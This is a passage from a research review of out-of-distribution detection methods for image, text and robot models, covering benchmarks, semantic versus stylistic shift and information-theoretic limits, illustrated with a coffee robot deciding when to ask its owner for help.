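Some of these figures may be too high. Li and colleagues report that the softmax score accepted 70% of iNaturalist images for a ResNet-50, a standard image network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports 43% for the same architecture and score. One possible reason is that the usual benchmark contains only plants from iNaturalist. Mislabelled test images also inflate the error rates, because accepting a picture that does show a familiar class counts as an error. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares full test sets with smaller samples from which annotators had removed such pictures. For one strong network, the lowest FPR@95 on Textures was 21% on the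 full set and 10% on the cleaned sample. Mislabelling is a weaker explanation for the errors on ImageNet-OOD, where Li and colleagues' networks did worst, because its creators inspected every image.

Two narrower tests by Li and colleagues show the confusion more directly. The first used only the "Striped" category from Textures. All the output-based scores did about as well as chance at separating these images from ImageNet photographs, because the networks were as confident about stripes as about familiar objects.

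The second test used ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had assigned more than one valid label, as they might for a picture of a desk that also shows a keyboard and a mouse. The networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones, and the AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. The energy score also had this problem, although it handled the ambiguous input in the table above. Both logits in that row were as large as a clear truck's, but real networks may not produce such large logits for ambiguous inputs.

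Classification errors cause a similar overlap. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when classifiers were trained on data with some wrong labels, the familiar images they misclassified often had energy scores in the same range as unfamiliar images. Low-confidence cases made up 93% of those errors. When the scores overlap, a detector that relies on them cannot distinguish hard familiar inputs from new ones.

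Very high confidence can also make inputs numerically impossible to rank by softmax score. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the score sometimes reaches exactly 1.00000 for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Li and colleagues' text experiment used BART, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on its own dataset, Multi-NLI. At the 95% threshold, the four scores accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a second inference dataset built from image captions. For QNLI, adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the acceptance rate is above 92% in the paper's main text but 83% to 88% in its detailed results. The QNLI result is more worrying because the model's labels were not designed for that task, which pairs a question with a passage that may or may not answer it.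 SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the model may still judge the accepted examples correctly.

### Near and far inputs on current benchmarks

Yahiaoui and colleagues' results for networks trained on ImageNet allow a direct comparison of near and far inputs. The near sets contain photographs of classes similar to ImageNet's, and the far sets contain plants, textures and other pictures.

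| Network and score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR@95, near | FPR@95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 76% | 85% | 66% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, energy | 76% | 89% | 69% | 38% |
| Vision transformer, softmax | 74% | 86% | 82% | 52% |
| Vision transformer, energy | 62% | 79% | 93% | 85% |

On the ResNet-50, the energy score is clearly better than softmax for far inputs and no better for near ones. On the transformer, it is worse for both. So a developer who chose a score by its results on far inputs could gain nothing on near ones.

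With newer networks, detection is nearly solved on some far sets, but near sets are still difficult. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight networks and picked the best detector for each network and test set. A developer could not make that choice without knowing in advance what kind of new inputs to expect. Averaged over the networks, the best FPR@95 was 5% for plants and 13% for a broad collection of photographs, but 28%, 37% and 49% for three sets of nearer classes.

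Their own test set was harder still, with 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. The average acceptance rate was 70%, and the best single result was 64%. Depending on the network, the softmax score accepted between 71% and 86% of the photographs, and the energy score between 67% and 89%. These photographs had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they are harder than a typical new object. But they came through the same collection process as the familiar images, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing a different style of photograph.

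Vision-language models, which match images to written labels, show the same gap. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) classified 18% of images in the Textures dataset as familiar, but 61% and 70% of images in two datasets that more closely resemble the known images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also gave such models a list of labels for things outside the 1,000 classes, and scored each image by the share of its total similarity that went to the familiar labels. The best model's FPR@95 was 72% with the familiar labels alone. It fell to 51% when a language model suggested closely related classes, and to 6% when the list contained the correct names of the new objects. So this model's features did distinguish most of the new objects from the familiar ones, but a score that compared only familiar labels missed the difference. A coffee robot could use the same method, but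 someone would have to think of vases in advance and add "vase" to its list.

### How useful the ranking still is

Supporters of confidence scores can reply that the scores were meant to catch errors and do so well. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods on many sources of failure and found that none beat softmax confidence overall. Softmax was best or close to best on ordinary test data and on every kind of shift except new classes. This is an advantage for an agent that asks questions. If a purple counter leaves the robot's judgement correct and confident, the robot has no reason to ask about it. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing the detection of errors and of unfamiliar inputs together, since a deployed system will face both.

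New classes are an exception because a classifier that must choose a known label is always wrong about them, so a good error detector would flag every such input. A reward model can be right about a new object by luck, but its confidence is no evidence that it is right.

Hendrycks and Gimpel already warned that softmax probabilities are misleading on their own, and recommended them only for ranking inputs. The ranking does carry information, since at the 95% threshold the ResNet-50's softmax score flags 34% of near inputs, about seven times as many as flagging 5% of inputs at random would. Suppose a robot's trigger worked equally well, and one kitchen in a hundred contained something new that mattered. The robot would ask about 14 needless questions for every useful one, and would carry on without asking in two-thirds of the kitchens where it should have stopped.

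## Changed appearance and changed meaning: what detectors respond to

A detector can flag a photograph of a new object because the object is new, or because the photograph has unusual lighting, framing or style. An AUROC doesn't show which. Finding out requires test images that differ from the training data only in their objects or only in their appearance.

### Why earlier test sets mixed the two

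Researchers usually take unfamiliar images from a second dataset whose classes don't overlap with the training classes. That dataset tends to differ in subjects, cameras and collection method, so its images also look different. According to *COOkeD*, near out-of-distribution (OOD) sets change only the classes, while far OOD sets also change the appearance, which makes them easier to detect.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) examines the test sets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some, such as Textures and iNaturalist, cover a narrow domain, so a detector can do well by recognising the domain. Others contain familiar things under new names. In one set, "pastry dough" counts as new, although ImageNet has a class for dough. In another, "basin" counts as new, although many of the basin pictures are indistinguishable from ImageNet's photographs of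 lakesides.

Their own test set, also called ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 photographs from 637 new classes. They took the photographs from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the 1,000 classes came from, so the new and familiar images went through the same collection process. They removed any class that contains one of the 1,000 or falls within one. They also removed all living things, because WordNet, the database that organises the labels, has gaps there, such as not listing cattle as herbivores. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye, leaving out look-alikes such as violas and violins, and six more hours checking for mislabelled images. The match in appearance can't be perfect, because a new kind of object usually has some new shapes and textures.

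### Drawings of known things, photographs of new ones

Yang and colleagues used three datasets of ImageNet's own classes to test changes in appearance alone. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with blur, noise and similar corruptions. They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A detector of new classes should rank the photographs in ImageNet-OOD as less familiar than any picture of a known class, however odd it looks.

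The table gives the average AUROC for four of the detectors. The columns differ in which images of known classes the detectors had to distinguish from images of new classes. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and ViM combines features with logits.

| Detector | Sketches | Other renditions | Corrupted photographs | Ordinary photographs |
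|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 46.4% | 48.0% | 55.5% | 79.8% |
| Energy | 39.9% | 38.9% | 51.5% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 31.8% | 35.9% | 46.4% | 79.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.3% | 36.9% | 39.7% | 59.3% |

All nine detectors scored below 50% against sketches and against other renditions, so they usually rated a drawing of a known object as more novel than a photograph of a new one. Softmax was the least affected.

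On the clean comparison with ordinary photographs, the best of the newer methods reached 80.7%, less than one point above softmax. These methods had shown a larger advantage on OpenImage-O, an earlier set of new classes from a different source, where ViM beat softmax by 4.3 points and ASH-B, which discards most of a late layer's activations before scoring, beat it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's advantage disappeared and ASH-B was 0.3 points worse than softmax. Among the images on which these methods disagreed most with softmax, Yang and colleagues found that ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B pictures that contain text. Some of the apparent progress in finding new classes therefore came from getting better at telling one image collection from another.

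These AUROCs show how often an agent would waste a question. Suppose an agent has one sketch of a known object and one photograph of a new object, and may ask about only one of them. It asks about whichever has the lower familiarity score. It picks the harmless sketch 60% of the time with the energy score (100 − 39.9), 54% with softmax and 74% with nearest neighbours, all worse than choosing at random.

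This calculation is too harsh because it treats every question about a sketch as wasted, when the network may have misread the sketch. Another of Yang and colleagues' tests avoids the problem by counting only images the network classified correctly. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 75% of the new-class photographs. At that setting, the energy score also flagged 19% of correctly classified ordinary photographs, 61% of correctly classified renditions and 67% of correctly classified corrupted photographs. The figures for softmax were 18%, 42% and 54%. With a trigger that behaved like the energy score, the coffee robot would ask three useful questions about four new objects, and 61 needless ones about 100 familiar scenes that it already judged correctly despite their unfamiliar style.

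Greater distance from the training data is unlikely, by itself, to explain why some detectors catch renditions of known classes more easily than new classes. The researchers divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by the distance from each image to the closest ImageNet photograph, measured with a separate network that had learned its features from other photographs without labels. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and a third method called ReAct still detected the renditions better than the new classes. For the energy score, the lines fitted to the two sets started about nine points of AUROC apart. For softmax, the difference was not statistically significant. Another network's features might give different distances.

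Zooming in on a photograph can be enough to make detectors rate a recognisable object as less familiar. A ResNet-50 identified an ostrich in one photograph with almost 100% confidence, and energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked the image as more familiar than 99% of the new-class photographs. After the researchers zoomed in, the network still identified the ostrich with 98% confidence, and softmax still ranked the image as more familiar than 95% of the new-class photographs. Energy now ranked it above 84% of them, and ViM and ReAct above only 61% to 62%.

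The researchers also tried networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about any class, so detectors using it should rate no image as more familiar than another, giving AUROCs near 50%. The AUROCs for ImageNet-OOD were near 50%, which is good evidence that the new photographs match the old ones in basic appearance. But the detectors tended to flag heavily blurred images as unfamiliar and to rate very noisy ones as more familiar than clean photographs. Some of a detector's response to appearance must therefore come from the network's structure, before any learning. Structure alone can't explain the results on trained networks, because untrained networks tended to make the ImageNet-R renditions look more familiar than ordinary photographs, while trained ones did the opposite.

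### Evidence that meaning matters more

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) seems to contradict these results. In it, Long, Zhang and colleagues graded both kinds of change instead of sorting images into familiar and unfamiliar. They started from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as comparable lists of numbers. Using captions that differed only in subject or only in style, they learned to split each list into a half for subject and a half for style. They then sorted more than 11 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of subject change and eight levels of style change, based on their distance from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

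For most of the eight detectors tested, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points between the smallest and the largest change of subject. Changes of style had a smaller effect and mostly lowered AUROC. The softmax score's AUROC rose by about 5.6 points with each level of subject change and fell by about 2 with each level of style change.

Most of the conflict between the two studies arises because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues compared new classes with restyled known ones. Long and colleagues counted every graded image as unfamiliar and asked what made it easier to detect, so a restyled picture of a known class could never count as a false alarm. ImageNet-21K also contains few drastic changes of style. When Long and colleagues generated images in 51 artistic styles, including stained glass and papercut, several detectors flagged the images more readily as the style became stranger,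 which agrees with the sketch results. The comparison between subject and style also depends on where the researchers set the levels for each, because the two have no common unit.

The studies disagree about nearest neighbours. Long and colleagues found it the most responsive to subject, at 6.6 points per level, but it came last of the nine methods in Yang and colleagues' clean comparison.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* supports part of the ImageNet-OOD finding. In its tests of a ResNet-50, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the familiar set, the energy score detected ImageNet-R's renditions with an AUROC of 87%, compared with 80% for an easier set of new classes and 75% for a harder one. But the AUROC for ImageNet-C's corrupted photographs was only 68%, so detectors respond strongly to some changes in appearance and weakly to others. *Beyond Binary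 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for looking at differences within each kind of shift because the risks and suitable remedies vary.

More recent work on photographs mostly takes the finding as given. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites it, without replicating it, as a reason to build ImageNet-X, a test set that divides closely related ImageNet classes into known and new ones. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes restyled and corrupted pictures of known classes as confounding the model. Its new method did about as well as most similar methods when such pictures counted as familiar.

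### When is a cat a new class?

All these tests assume that someone can say which changes alter the label. Yang and colleagues found this difficult when they chose their classes. Suppose a classifier trained on pictures of dogs and vehicles sees a cat. The cat belongs to a new class if the labels mean "dog" and "vehicle", but the training data fit the labels "animal" and "vehicle" equally well, and under those labels the cat is just an animal with an unusual appearance.

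ImageNet-OOD leaves out such cases. For each ImageNet class, it finds the broadest category that still separates that class from the others, and excludes candidates that fall inside it. This makes the test cleaner but removes the cases most like the vase. The coffee robot's data fit both an owner who minds broken vases and one who doesn't, just as the classifier's data fit both readings of "dog". We can therefore learn little from ImageNet-OOD about how detectors handle novelty whose meaning the training data left open.

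The training labels can determine whether a detector responds to a change. In *Semantic or Covariate?*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one network to tell 100 breeds of dog apart, and a second with the same breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. They then tested whether ten detectors could distinguish 26 new breeds from the familiar ones. On the first network, the energy score had an AUROC of 75%, and most of the other detectors also exceeded 70%. On the second, all ten were close to chance, at 48% to 53%, although the energy score still detected other new objects with an AUROC of 82%.

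Long and colleagues propose a definition that depends on the training labels. If μ_i is the average feature vector of class i, the semantic directions are the ones along which these averages differ:

S = span{μ_i − μ_j}

Everything outside S is covariate. A photograph's background is covariate if the labels name objects, but not if they name scenes. Similarly, the colour of the counter is irrelevant when the coffee robot makes coffee, but it matters if the owner asks for flowers to match the kitchen. Their experiment suggests that detectors built on a classifier miss changes outside S because of what training removes from the network's features.

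With a reward model, the label is a person's judgement, so what counts as semantic also depends on the person. In the earlier vase example, the quick route led the careful one by 2 + c points, where c is the reward for breaking the vase. Consider three owners who differ only in c:

| Owner's value for c | Gap in favour of the quick route | Owner's preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (doesn't care about the vase) | 2 | quick route, 88% |
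| −1 (likes it a little) | 1 | quick route, 73% |
| −10 (loves it) | −8 | careful route, 99.97% |

For the first owner, the vase changes only the appearance of the scene, as the purple counter does. For the second, it changes the scores but not the preferred route, so whether the change is "label-preserving" depends on whether the label is the score or the choice. An agent that only has to choose a route would gain little by asking this owner. For the third owner, the vase reverses the right choice. In this example, the vase changes the choice only if c is below −2.

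A detector whose only input is the kitchen scene gives all three scenes the same familiarity score, so the robot asks all three owners or none of them. Training a separate reward model for each owner would help only if that owner's comparisons had included something like a vase, and then the vase would no longer be new in the relevant sense. General knowledge about people might help more. Replacing cow's milk with almond milk barely changes the camera image, and most owners wouldn't mind, but a robot with information about nut allergies would have a good reason to ask.

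### Detecting mistakes instead of new classes

So far, flagging a familiar object in an unfamiliar style has counted as a false alarm if the object's label is unchanged. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that whether to flag it should depend on the classifier. A robust classifier that recognises a sketch should accept it, and a weaker one that would misclassify the same sketch should reject it. This goal is called failure detection. New-class detection looks only for classes missing from the training labels. Both goals call for rejecting new classes, but only failure detection also calls for rejecting pictures of known classes that the classifier gets wrong.

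Yang and colleagues scored their detectors both ways. When misclassified sketches counted as worth flagging, softmax's AUROC on the mixture of sketches and new classes rose from 46.4% to 76.8%, and the energy score's rose from 39.9% to 70.9%. The detectors' scores were the same in both tests, so the networks must have misclassified many of the sketches, and a large share of the apparently wasted questions would have been worth asking. Nearest neighbours remained slightly worse than chance, at 47.2%. Softmax performed best in all five failure-detection comparisons.

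A small gain in new-class detection can make an agent less safe. Using the largest logit as the familiarity score gave 80.5% on the clean comparison, 0.7 points more than softmax, but it was 2.8 points worse at detecting failures. It was no better than softmax at separating new classes from correctly classified photographs, so the gain came from ranking the network's mistakes as more familiar. An agent that used this score would ask less often about the familiar inputs it was getting wrong.

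Researchers still disagree about how much a detector should react to changes in appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch covariate shifts because they can make a network's output unreliable. Its detector, tuned only on new classes, also detected changes in appearance, which the paper counts as a strength. Li and colleagues point out that for mild shifts, such as images from a different hospital, users may prefer a model that still works on the shifted images to one that flags them.

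Averly and Chao's results suggest that better models ease the conflict. The more accurately a classifier handled restyled images, the easier it was to detect the ones it still got wrong.

Failure detection is the better goal for an agent that asks for help, because an answer is most useful where the agent would otherwise be wrong. But it is harder to test on a reward model than on a classifier. Testers can check a classifier's answer for a sketch of an ostrich against the correct label, but to check a reward model's judgment of a new kitchen, they have to ask the owner.

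### Text and robots

Convolutional networks are known to respond to texture and other surface detail, so detectors for text or robots might behave differently. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates semantic shift from background shift, a change in the style or domain of a text that leaves the possible labels the same. A request translated into Swahili would be an extreme background shift. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, detectors that used the probability a language model assigned to the text caught background shift better, and detectors based on the classifier's confidence caught semantic shift better. This is consistent with the image results, in which softmax confidence was the method least affected by sketches. A developer can therefore partly choose which kind of change to detect. But both approaches generally failed on "challenge" datasets,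 which researchers design to expose a model's weaknesses.

In robotics, much of the recent work tries to predict failure directly. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, note that an unusual view may be harmless and that a failure may follow a familiar one. They altered the camera images given to OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, on five simulated tasks, changing the appearance but not the objects or goals. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced successful runs from 57 in 100 to 17. Shifting the colours produced no failures in 100 runs, even though OpenVLA failed 43 times with unaltered images. That result is strange and needs checking before anyone concludes that colour is harmless. The rectangle clearly did harm, and a robot would usually have been right to ask for help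 when it saw one.

Mahato and Ren also trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the moments before a failure. Its AUROC was 97% on failed runs with the rectangle, although the test reused the training tasks and starting positions. The AUROC was 69% on failed runs with a shaking camera, which the classifier hadn't trained on. With unaltered images, it gave more than three warnings per run, too many for a person to answer patiently.

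Two other robot systems look for changes that affect the robot's behaviour. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) measures novelty in the features that the robot's control network computes, because unusual features indicate failure better than unusual raw images do. This should help with new wallpaper if the features ignore it, but they must still register the vase. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that starts from a random action and refines it step by step. If the refinement repeatedly departs from the pattern learned from human demonstrations, a person takes over.

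In the simulated tests of OpenVLA and EqC, a fixed rule determines whether the robot has succeeded. Under such a rule, a coffee robot could knock a vase off the counter, deliver the coffee and still count as successful. A monitor trained to predict failures under that rule would not be trained to flag the broken vase.

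## Information a trained network discards before a detector sees it

Most detectors work on a network's features or outputs rather than the camera image, so what they can detect depends on how much information the network discards during training. Researchers have studied this with proofs and direct tests of the features.

### Same features, same score

Write φ(x) for a network's features on an input x, and g for whatever formula turns those features into a familiarity score. If a clear counter x and a counter with a vase x′ have the same features, then

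s(x′) = g(φ(x′)) = g(φ(x)) = s(x)

for every possible g. Scores based on outputs are no exception, because the network computes its outputs from its features. Combining several scores doesn't help either.

Two scenes rarely have exactly the same features, but a similar limit holds when the features of familiar and new scenes overlap. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of outcomes differs between them. If the feature distributions of familiar and new kitchens are 0.1 apart, any rule based on those features that accepts 95% of the familiar kitchens must accept at least 85% of the new ones.

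The limit applies only to the layer that the detector reads. An earlier layer may still represent the vase, and so may another network.

### The label blindness theorem

*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* gives a theorem with conditions under which training removes a whole aspect of the input, stated in terms of entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information I(x; y) is how much learning x reduces that uncertainty, and it is zero if x and y are independent.

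A representation z of an input x is sufficient for a task y if I(x; y | z) = 0, which means that someone who already knows z learns nothing more about y from x. It is minimal if every other sufficient representation contains enough information to compute it. The theorem assumes that training finds a sufficient representation that minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term is the cost of storing information about the input, and β sets how much each useful bit is worth.

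Suppose the input has two independent parts, x1 and x2, and x1 alone determines the training task. Then, by the theorem, I(x2; z) = 0, so the features contain no information about x2. This is because all sufficient representations have the same I(z; y), so the loss is lowest for the one that stores the least information about the input. For example, a cup may be in any of four places (2 bits) and a jar may be open or closed (1 bit), while the task is to say where the cup is. Storing only the cup's place takes 2 bits and storing the jar's state as well takes 3, but both give the same 2 bits about the task. With β = 2, the losses are −2 and −1, so training discards the jar's state.

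A developer might train a network only on faces with certain expressions and expect the detector to flag the others. If expression is independent of what the training task needs, it remains independent when faces are selected by expression, and the network's features still contain no information about it. A detector built on those features can't tell the included expressions from the excluded ones.

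Exact independence is rare, so the paper uses Fano's inequality for cases close to it. If e is the probability of error when guessing y from z, and y has K possible values, then

H_b(e) + e log(K − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

where H_b(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With two equally likely labels, the second term on the left is zero. The error rate is then at least 50% if the features hold no information about the label, 32% if they hold a tenth of a bit and 11% if they hold half a bit.

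### Held-out faces, cars and dishes

The paper's Adjacent benchmark holds out a random quarter of the classes in each dataset and trains on the rest. The datasets contain seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. Three of the methods tested learn from the images without labels. SimCLR learns to match altered copies of the same picture, another method to recognise how far a picture has been rotated, and a diffusion model to fill in masked parts. CLIPN, a vision-language model, had no further training on these datasets. The table gives the AUROCs.

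| Method | Faces | Cars | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, softmax score | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion model | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

Most of the results from training without labels are close to chance. Yet the same SimCLR detector distinguished each of these datasets from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of at least 98%, because the pictures differ in many other ways. On held-out classes of CIFAR-10, which look less alike than two car models do, it reached 78%, compared with 85% for the classifier.

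CLIPN's results depend on how the labels appear in its pretraining data. Many captions name car models and dishes, but pictures captioned "angry" often contain no face, and one shows a fist. Another of CLIPN's scoring rules did better on faces, at 58.7%.

Training with labels was no cure. At the 95% threshold, the classifier still accepted 81% to 89% of the held-out images as familiar.

These numbers show that the detectors failed, but the features may still have contained the information. A distance computed over hundreds of features can hide differences in the few that are informative.

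### Applying the theorem to a reward model

The paper covers training without labels, so applying its reasoning to an owner's comparisons, which are labels, is an extension. The argument needs only that the training target depend on x1 alone. Let x1 be everything that decided the owner's choices, such as speed and spills, and let x2 be the other objects on the counter. The theorem requires x1 to determine the choices exactly, but human choices are too noisy for that. Even so, the network then needs to store only the probability of each choice, which still depends only on x1. If training found a minimal representation, a scene's features would hold no information about the other objects.

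Independence is one of two doubtful assumptions here, since a vase hides part of the counter and may force the arm to take a slower route.

The second is that training had a reason to remove the vase. Suppose the training counters held jars, books and plants that never affected a judgement. Storing them would have used capacity, so the network may have learned to ignore objects, and would probably ignore a vase too. But if every counter was clear, a feature that responds to vases was never active in training and did not affect the loss. It could survive from the random starting weights or from earlier training on other data, and a detector could then use it. A robot trained only on clear counters may therefore be better able to notice a vase, even though it hasn't learned what vases are worth.

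### How much information survives

Researchers can measure what the features retain by training a classifier to tell familiar inputs from new ones using only those features. This classifier is called an oracle because it is trained on examples of the new inputs, which a real detector doesn't have. Its accuracy estimates the best that any score based on those features could do.

*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) compared oracles with ordinary detectors. One network learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and another learned 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and the remaining classes served as the new ones. A second oracle used the features of a network also trained on the new classes, to show what the same architecture could have achieved. The table gives AUROCs, using the better of two types of oracle.

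| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Oracle on the same features | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Oracle on features trained with the new classes | 98.7% | 82.2% |

The features held much of the information the CIFAR-10 oracle needed, although a network that compressed as far as possible would have kept little of it, since three bits are enough to name one of six classes. Of the 21-point gap between the largest logit and the last row, about 13 points came from a poor score and 8 from missing information. On CIFAR-100, the poor score accounted for more than four fifths of the gap. But the CIFAR-100 figure in the last row is itself low, so the networks may have lacked information about those classes even after training on them.

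Garrepalli also trained networks to reconstruct each image from their features while classifying it, which forces the features to retain more information. On CIFAR-10, the oracle's AUROC rose from 90.5% to 98.3%. The AUROC from using the largest logit as the detector rose by only about one point, so that detector used almost none of the extra information.

In an example from Li and colleagues, training seems to have discarded much more. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. Nothing in the task required it to tell dogs from cats. To detect the dogs, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much the features usually vary. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs'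 features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. The remaining directions might still separate them, and an oracle would have been a stronger test.

Li and colleagues trained oracles on the features of four other networks, all trained on ImageNet. Even these oracles could not cleanly separate ImageNet photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. They call the remaining error irreducible, but their oracles were linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might find differences that these missed.

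The same experiments show that irrelevant features interfere with detection. When the researchers used the new images to choose which feature directions to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals, so a developer can't choose the directions in advance without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

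Training on examples of novelty has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last category. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

### What broad pretraining keeps

A network trained on millions of varied images should be more likely to represent a vase than one trained only on kitchens. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve networks of different sizes and training histories. The largest, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, was trained on internet-scale image data without labels. Its oracle still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the error due to indistinguishable features shrank only slowly as the networks grew. Ordinary detectors scored well below the oracle.

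Five points of error is small compared with the failures of ordinary detectors, so this result supports pretraining more than it undermines it. A detector that used the largest logit as its score accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD photographs as familiar with a standard ResNet-50, and 45% with the large DINOv2 network. In a comparison of 54 networks, AUROC was much higher for the best networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD comes from that collection, so these networks had probably been trained on many of the supposedly new objects.

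For an agent, that overlap is an advantage. A vase may be missing from the owner's comparisons but common in the network's pretraining data. The label blindness theorem doesn't cover pretraining that uses labels, and CLIPN's results on cars and dishes show how much information such pretraining can preserve. In the earlier experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues, giving a vision-language model the names of the new objects cut its FPR@95 to 6%, which also suggests that pretraining can preserve this information.

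A reward model built on a broadly pretrained network probably keeps more than what predicts reward, contrary to the strong form of the premise. A weaker form is better supported, that the features may represent the vase but preference training doesn't identify which of thousands of directions a detector should monitor. Later training could also remove some of what pretraining supplied, and these experiments on image classifiers can't show how much a reward model would lose.

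### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on the largest logit respond mainly to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to new ones, even when the network represents them. A logit is a weighted sum of features, and training makes those features respond to patterns in the known classes. A new object usually activates fewer of them, so the largest logit is lower.

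They first cite evidence that new objects produce smaller feature vectors. In their own network, trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, a familiar image activated about ten features above a threshold of 1, and a new one activated only about six.

In a second experiment, the researchers checked whether the quiet features describe the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs and trains, and held out seven, including cats and buses. They then blurred the object in each familiar image, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. If a feature normally raised the logit and fell when the object was blurred, they expected it to detect familiar parts.

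For the held-out image that the detector rated most novel, weak responses from the features that detect familiar parts lowered the largest logit by 6.2. Features that normally respond to an absence lowered it by another 1.1, and all other features combined lowered it by less than 0.2. Across 857 new images, the features that detect familiar parts explained almost all the variation in the detector's score.

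This is good evidence about the largest logit, although part of the result follows from how that score is computed. The logit is a sum of mostly familiar features, so it falls mainly when those features are lost. The evidence doesn't show that the features themselves contain nothing new.

The distinction matters for the coffee robot because a vase adds something to the scene and takes little away. The cup, the machine and the edge of the counter are still visible and activate their usual features. A score that measures the absence of familiar features would barely change unless the vase blocked the view of something else. It would change more if the owner put the coffee machine away, even though that gives the robot no reason to ask about vases.

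*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a related problem, in which new categories are so similar to known ones that a classifier confuses them with high confidence. A new object of this kind has most of the familiar features, so its largest logit stays high.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to detect new features directly. They describe a detector that had learned rockets as normal and failed to flag airplanes because the two have similar features. Their method adds a second score based on how much of the input the network's computation leaves unexplained. It uses a type of network whose computation on a given image reduces to a single linear map, and compares that map with the image. The less closely they align, the more of the image counts as novel.

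Adding this score reduced the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. AUROC improved less over a strong method based on familiar features, rising from 86.4% to 89.3% on images of products with defects and from 99.1% to 99.3% on CIFAR-10, where little room for improvement remained. A detector designed for small defects scored 99.1% on the product images.

The second score uses the input as well as the encoding, so it can in principle distinguish two images with identical final features, and the identical-representation argument doesn't apply to it. But an unexplained detail may be unimportant, such as a new pattern on the wallpaper.

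### Features that the final weights ignore

A network can also compute a useful feature and then lose it in the final layer. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the attenuation hypothesis, which holds that when the final layer computes a class's logit, small weights suppress features that don't help to recognise that class. Some of those features could have revealed an unfamiliar object.

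The detector compares an image's features with the average for its predicted class, both before and after this weighting, and multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit. In one example, the average logit was 8.96 for images of a known class and 8.14 for new objects that the network had confidently assigned to that class. The detector's score separated the two groups more clearly, averaging 0.65 for the known class and 0.37 for the new objects.

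A test that removed parts of the method gives mixed support to the explanation. The researchers used a measure that rewards both naming known objects correctly and rejecting new ones, with 1 as the maximum. These are the results for NINCO, a set of new objects whose creators took care to exclude ImageNet's classes:

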